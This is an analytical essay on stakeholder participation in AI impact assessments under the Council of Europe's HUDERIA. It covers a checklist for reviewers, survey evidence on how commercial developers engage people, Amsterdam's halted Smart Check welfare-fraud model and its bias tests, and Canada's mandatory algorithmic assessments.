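Another sign is that abandoning the system was never an option. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) treats consent as one of three conditions for meaningful participation, along with being informed and having agency. The Council of Europe leaves room for refusal, because a team drawing up its Mitigation Plan can return to the zero questions about whether the system should exist. That opportunity is of little use if the city signed a five-year contract before meeting any claimants, so the date of the contract is worth checking.

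It is also suspicious if no decision changed, but this is weaker evidence because participants may have agreed with the plan or asked for something illegal. A visible change can also be minor. In Amsterdam, residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers for the scan bikes, and the city added them. ECNL and SocietyInside rightly present this as evidence of direct influence on the product, but they don't report that residents had a similar say in whether the city used the bikes at all.

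If the team rejected advice, it should be able to say why. The ECNL framework goes furthest beyond HUDERIA on this point. More than 300 people and groups contributed to the framework, which has three elements: a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. For impact to be visible, people's involvement must contribute significantly to a decision or bring the product, service or organisation closer to the public interest. The organisation decides early who will respond to the findings, records which suggestions it accepts or rejects, and explains its reasons to participants. It then listens to their reaction and considers further changes before final deployment. Participants also help to evaluate the process. ECNL's summary of the framework, *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* (2025), adds that all commitments, findings and next steps should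 be public.

HUDERIA's 2024 text has no equivalent duty to explain why a team rejected advice. A written explanation gives claimants something specific to dispute and makes ignoring them more awkward, though the decision still isn't theirs. Like HUDERIA, the framework is voluntary, and its results are incomplete. After a pilot in 2023–2024, the social media platform Discord committed to using participants' feedback in its products and reporting the changes, but outsiders can verify this only once the changes appear. Amsterdam's residents valued knowing how much influence they had, so it is better to consult people honestly than to call them partners without giving them a partner's influence.

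### A checklist for a completed SEP

A reviewer can put these questions to the deployer and ask for the document that supports each answer:

1. Did the objective state which decisions people could influence, and did the team share it with them before they agreed to take part?
2. Did at least one method give people the level of influence that the objective promised?
3. Did the people most at risk take part, with pay and practical support where they needed it?
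4. Did they have independent advice, and enough time between receiving the information and giving their views?
5. Did they add at least one topic to the agenda?
6. Could the deployer still have changed or abandoned the system when they spoke?
7. Does the Mitigation Plan show what became of each recommendation, with reasons for every rejection?
8. Did participants see that response and have a chance to answer it?
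9. Can someone who never took part find out how to complain and obtain a remedy?

A "no" to question 6 is the most damaging, because good answers to the others cannot make up for it.

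## What the evidence shows about whether engagement works

The Council of Europe piloted HUDERIA before adopting it. Pak, a legal adviser to the drafting committee, reports in the presentation *Introducing the HUDERIA* that seven states volunteered and five of them submitted an AI system for a test run in June and early July 2024. A few weeks may be enough to find out whether officials can answer the COBRA questions, but that is very little time to find affected people, explain a system to them, let them organise and show them what changed.

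The training and expert meetings that followed were mainly for the people who carry out assessments, although civil society representatives also attended the first course, the HUDERIA Academy of June 2025. The Council of Europe planned to bring 20 to 25 technical experts to the first HUDERIA Platform, held directly afterward, to say how practical the method is for "those building and deploying AI systems", according to its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025). The second Platform meeting, in February 2026, focused on the COBRA resources and an online tool. Participants also discussed grievance mechanisms and future parts of the HUDERIA Model, but the Council of Europe lists no session on the SEP itself.

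Training numbers and expert feedback can show whether organisations are able to use HUDERIA, but not whether affected people benefit from it. Similar practices elsewhere offer some evidence on that.

### What commercial developers do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the hopes people attach to engagement against what AI developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, which included governments, international bodies and campaign groups but no private companies. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

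The documents name five benefits. The last column below gives the researchers' own estimate of how far current commercial practice delivers each one.

| Expected benefit | Organisations naming it | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the system's social setting | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
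| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, and limited in scope |

Developers mostly involve people who will use the product or can help sell it. Among external groups, respondents most often involved typical end-users (58%) and domain experts (23%). Only 11% involved affected people who do not use the system, although 32% said their system affects such people. Similarly, 4% involved the general public, although 28% said their system affects it. Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected an impact on it.

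A non-significant result is weak evidence here, because only about 14 of the 130 respondents had involved affected non-users, and a test on so few could miss a moderate difference. The percentages show more firmly that most respondents whose systems affect non-users left those people out. The share is about two-thirds even if all 14 worked on such systems.

Engagement also tends to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which take place when a developer can still adjust the interface but has already decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with its users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own management or a client's had imposed the objective.

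Respondents' reasons for engaging people were largely commercial. They wanted to understand people's needs (58%) and make products more usable (48%), and only 11% wanted to give affected people agency. Eight of the ten interviewees saw a potential conflict between their organisation's commercial interests and what engagement might reveal. Seven mentioned conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". That interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about bad press.

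These are self-reports from a convenience sample. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a paid panel, and the rest through their own online networks. Most respondents were men based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse. The survey also covers commercial development, so its findings may not apply to a benefits agency, which has no sales to protect. But the agency may buy its model from a company that does, and its managers can be just as attached to a project.

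One result suggests that a legal duty would help. Only 28% of respondents engaged people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues propose a mandatory assessment at the start of a project that would require developers to report how they agreed the system's objective with affected communities. HUDERIA is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty unless a government writes it into law.

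Kallina and colleagues summarise earlier studies with consistent results. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 academic papers and found that most projects gave participants no influence over core objectives. Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder. In 2023, Groves and colleagues spoke to practitioners chosen because they favoured public participation. Even these practitioners rarely saw it in practice, and they often blamed the time and money it required.

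### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave engagement a better chance of working than most of these companies did. Its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, is unusually well documented because the city gave reporters its code and ran their tests on data it could not legally hand over. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published the results together. The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

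When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the city's figures. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, because it wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications among them. It hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

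Amsterdam already had a body that could speak for claimants, the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and work. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings with it. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the municipality's research platform, the council objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to the amount of personal data involved and to the lack of democratic control.

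The council also argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Officials were weighing the intrusion against honest mistakes as well as fraud. They wanted to catch those mistakes because people who receive too much have to pay it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

The city removed age and some other variables, and carried on. The council stopped taking part.

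### From the first test to the end of the pilot

The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice in those. In May 2022 the city tested it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model:

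| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share that it flags among those who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between the groups, reducing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it rests on a judgement about whose burden matters, which cannot be settled with statistics.

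The team corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases that had merited investigation and more to cases that had not. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

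In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at identifying applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

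The municipality's platform gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method, wrongful flags fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more useful because it includes detailed figures and code, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Neither account's comparison with the caseworkers is reliable, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot and there are no caseworker results from the same period. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

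Some of the problems were easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the score that triggered an investigation too low. Raising that score would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and the project's manager wanted about another year to work on it. Instead, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

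### What the advice changed and what the tests changed

The advice clearly changed the model's inputs. Both the journalists and the municipality's platform credit the council with getting potentially discriminatory variables removed. How many people this protected is less clear, because Lighthouse Reports compared the model before and after the reweighting, which does not isolate the effect of dropping age.

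The advice to stop did not have the same effect. The city kept going for another 20 months, until the pilot produced new evidence in November 2023. Groot Wassink said it would have been "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. The events of 2022 also suggest that the city responded more to test results than to objections, since it went ahead despite the council's objection when the reweighted model looked fair. It would probably have gone further if the pilot's results had been fair too.

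The Participation Council may still have had some indirect influence. Groot Wassink also mentioned the criticism that other parties would rightly have made, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate consulted by the city as an expert, recommended ending the project in early November. A written objection from claimants' representatives must have made the project harder to defend, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other criticism. openresearch.amsterdam notes that the elected city council shared many of the Participation Council's concerns. That does not prove that one persuaded the other, and elected members learned of the project only in March 2023, about when the city had planned to start the pilot.

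De Koning, the project manager, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have approved the model, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The group had reason to be emotional, since the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, says the risk of discrimination was one reason for opposing the pilot, and the pilot confirmed that risk.

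A better argument for the officials' side is that stopping Smart Check sent applicants back to human caseworkers, and the city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. The consultation let them respond to a model, but only after the city had chosen the problem the model was meant to solve.

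The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the decision by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. Rules that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) issued for a successor give the city's executive half the seats on the committee that nominates new members. They also bar former members of the old council from joining. The deployer therefore controls whether claimants have a standing body and helps to decide who sits on it.

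### Mandatory assessments

Amsterdam's register entry lists a Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment (IAMA) among the checks on Smart Check. The city therefore completed an assessment with a purpose similar to HUDERIA's, but still went ahead against the advice of claimants' representatives.

Canada goes further than HUDERIA by requiring federal agencies that automate administrative decisions to complete an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Canada is less strict about consulting affected people. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends including them in consultations on peer review "where possible". In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials committed to encouraging departments to consult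 outside groups.

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically, while officers make all refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's assessment of this system. The department reported consulting academics, the Privacy Commissioner and immigration lawyers, but did not list visa applicants. It rated the system's effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

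Das and colleagues then read applicants' posts on the discussion site Reddit. One applicant, who was pregnant, needed her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would harm later applications. Others had time-limited job offers. The posts come only from people who chose to write them, and only about 5% of the 3,227 collected dealt directly with this type of visa. They do not show that the model caused any delay, but they do show that waiting can itself be a serious harm, which a team would want to know before rating scale and reversibility. The questionnaire provides little space to record such knowledge, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

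Canada's public register of federal AI systems is little help in checking who took part in consultation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. The fields it describes include a system's purpose, users, supplier and data sources, but none records consultation. Adding one field for who took part and another for what changed as a result would let outsiders compare departments.

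Professionals often stand in for affected people in research as well. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system called Avola, researchers brought together city staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations, choosing the outside participants for their understanding of how such systems affect citizens. An ombudsman sees many complaints and can spot a pattern that no single claimant would notice, but does not see the cases of people who never complained.

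### Does participation make a bad system look good?

Some critics think participation without power can do harm because it makes a system look legitimate. A deployer can cite its consultation with people whenever someone questions the system, even if it didn't take their advice. Kallina and colleagues warn of "ethics washing" for this reason. They cite Greenwood's argument, from business ethics, that involving stakeholders does not automatically serve ethical goals if those stakeholders have little authority over decisions.

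Amsterdam provides some support for this view. On its platform, the municipality concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" and that the Participation Council could take part meaningfully, although the city had rejected the council's main recommendation. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city presents proportionality as one of the model's advantages but does not mention that the council had judged the model disproportionate.

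But the council was hard to use in this way because it wrote its own advice, said plainly that the experiment should end, and then withdrew. Reporters could quote its letter three years later. If officials had summarised three meetings in a report, they could accurately have written "concerns about certain variables, since addressed", which would have hidden the refusal. Teams using HUDERIA could copy this safeguard with little effort by letting participants write and publish their own conclusions.

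Defenders of consultation reply that it uncovers harms even when it transfers no power. The council's objection to age is a good example, and some evidence suggests that ordinary people can also propose remedies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, gave members of the public short stories about harm from AI in the news media and asked who should do what about it. The researchers had 228 proposals after merging duplicates and removing ideas unsuited to policy. But the stories were fictional, the participants were not people whom a particular system had harmed, and no deployer had to respond.

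The reply is right about knowledge, but it doesn't answer the complaint about power. Smart Check's developers used the council's knowledge to improve a model that the council did not want, and they could have used more of that knowledge. Van der Vliet helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, and someone with that background might well have told the team to check how the model treated parents. Testing can measure a disparity far more precisely than a meeting can, but only for the groups someone has decided to test.

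A binding vote for the Participation Council in March 2022 would have stopped Smart Check before it scored any live applications. It might also have stopped the tests that revealed the caseworkers' own bias, although the city could have run those tests without building a model.
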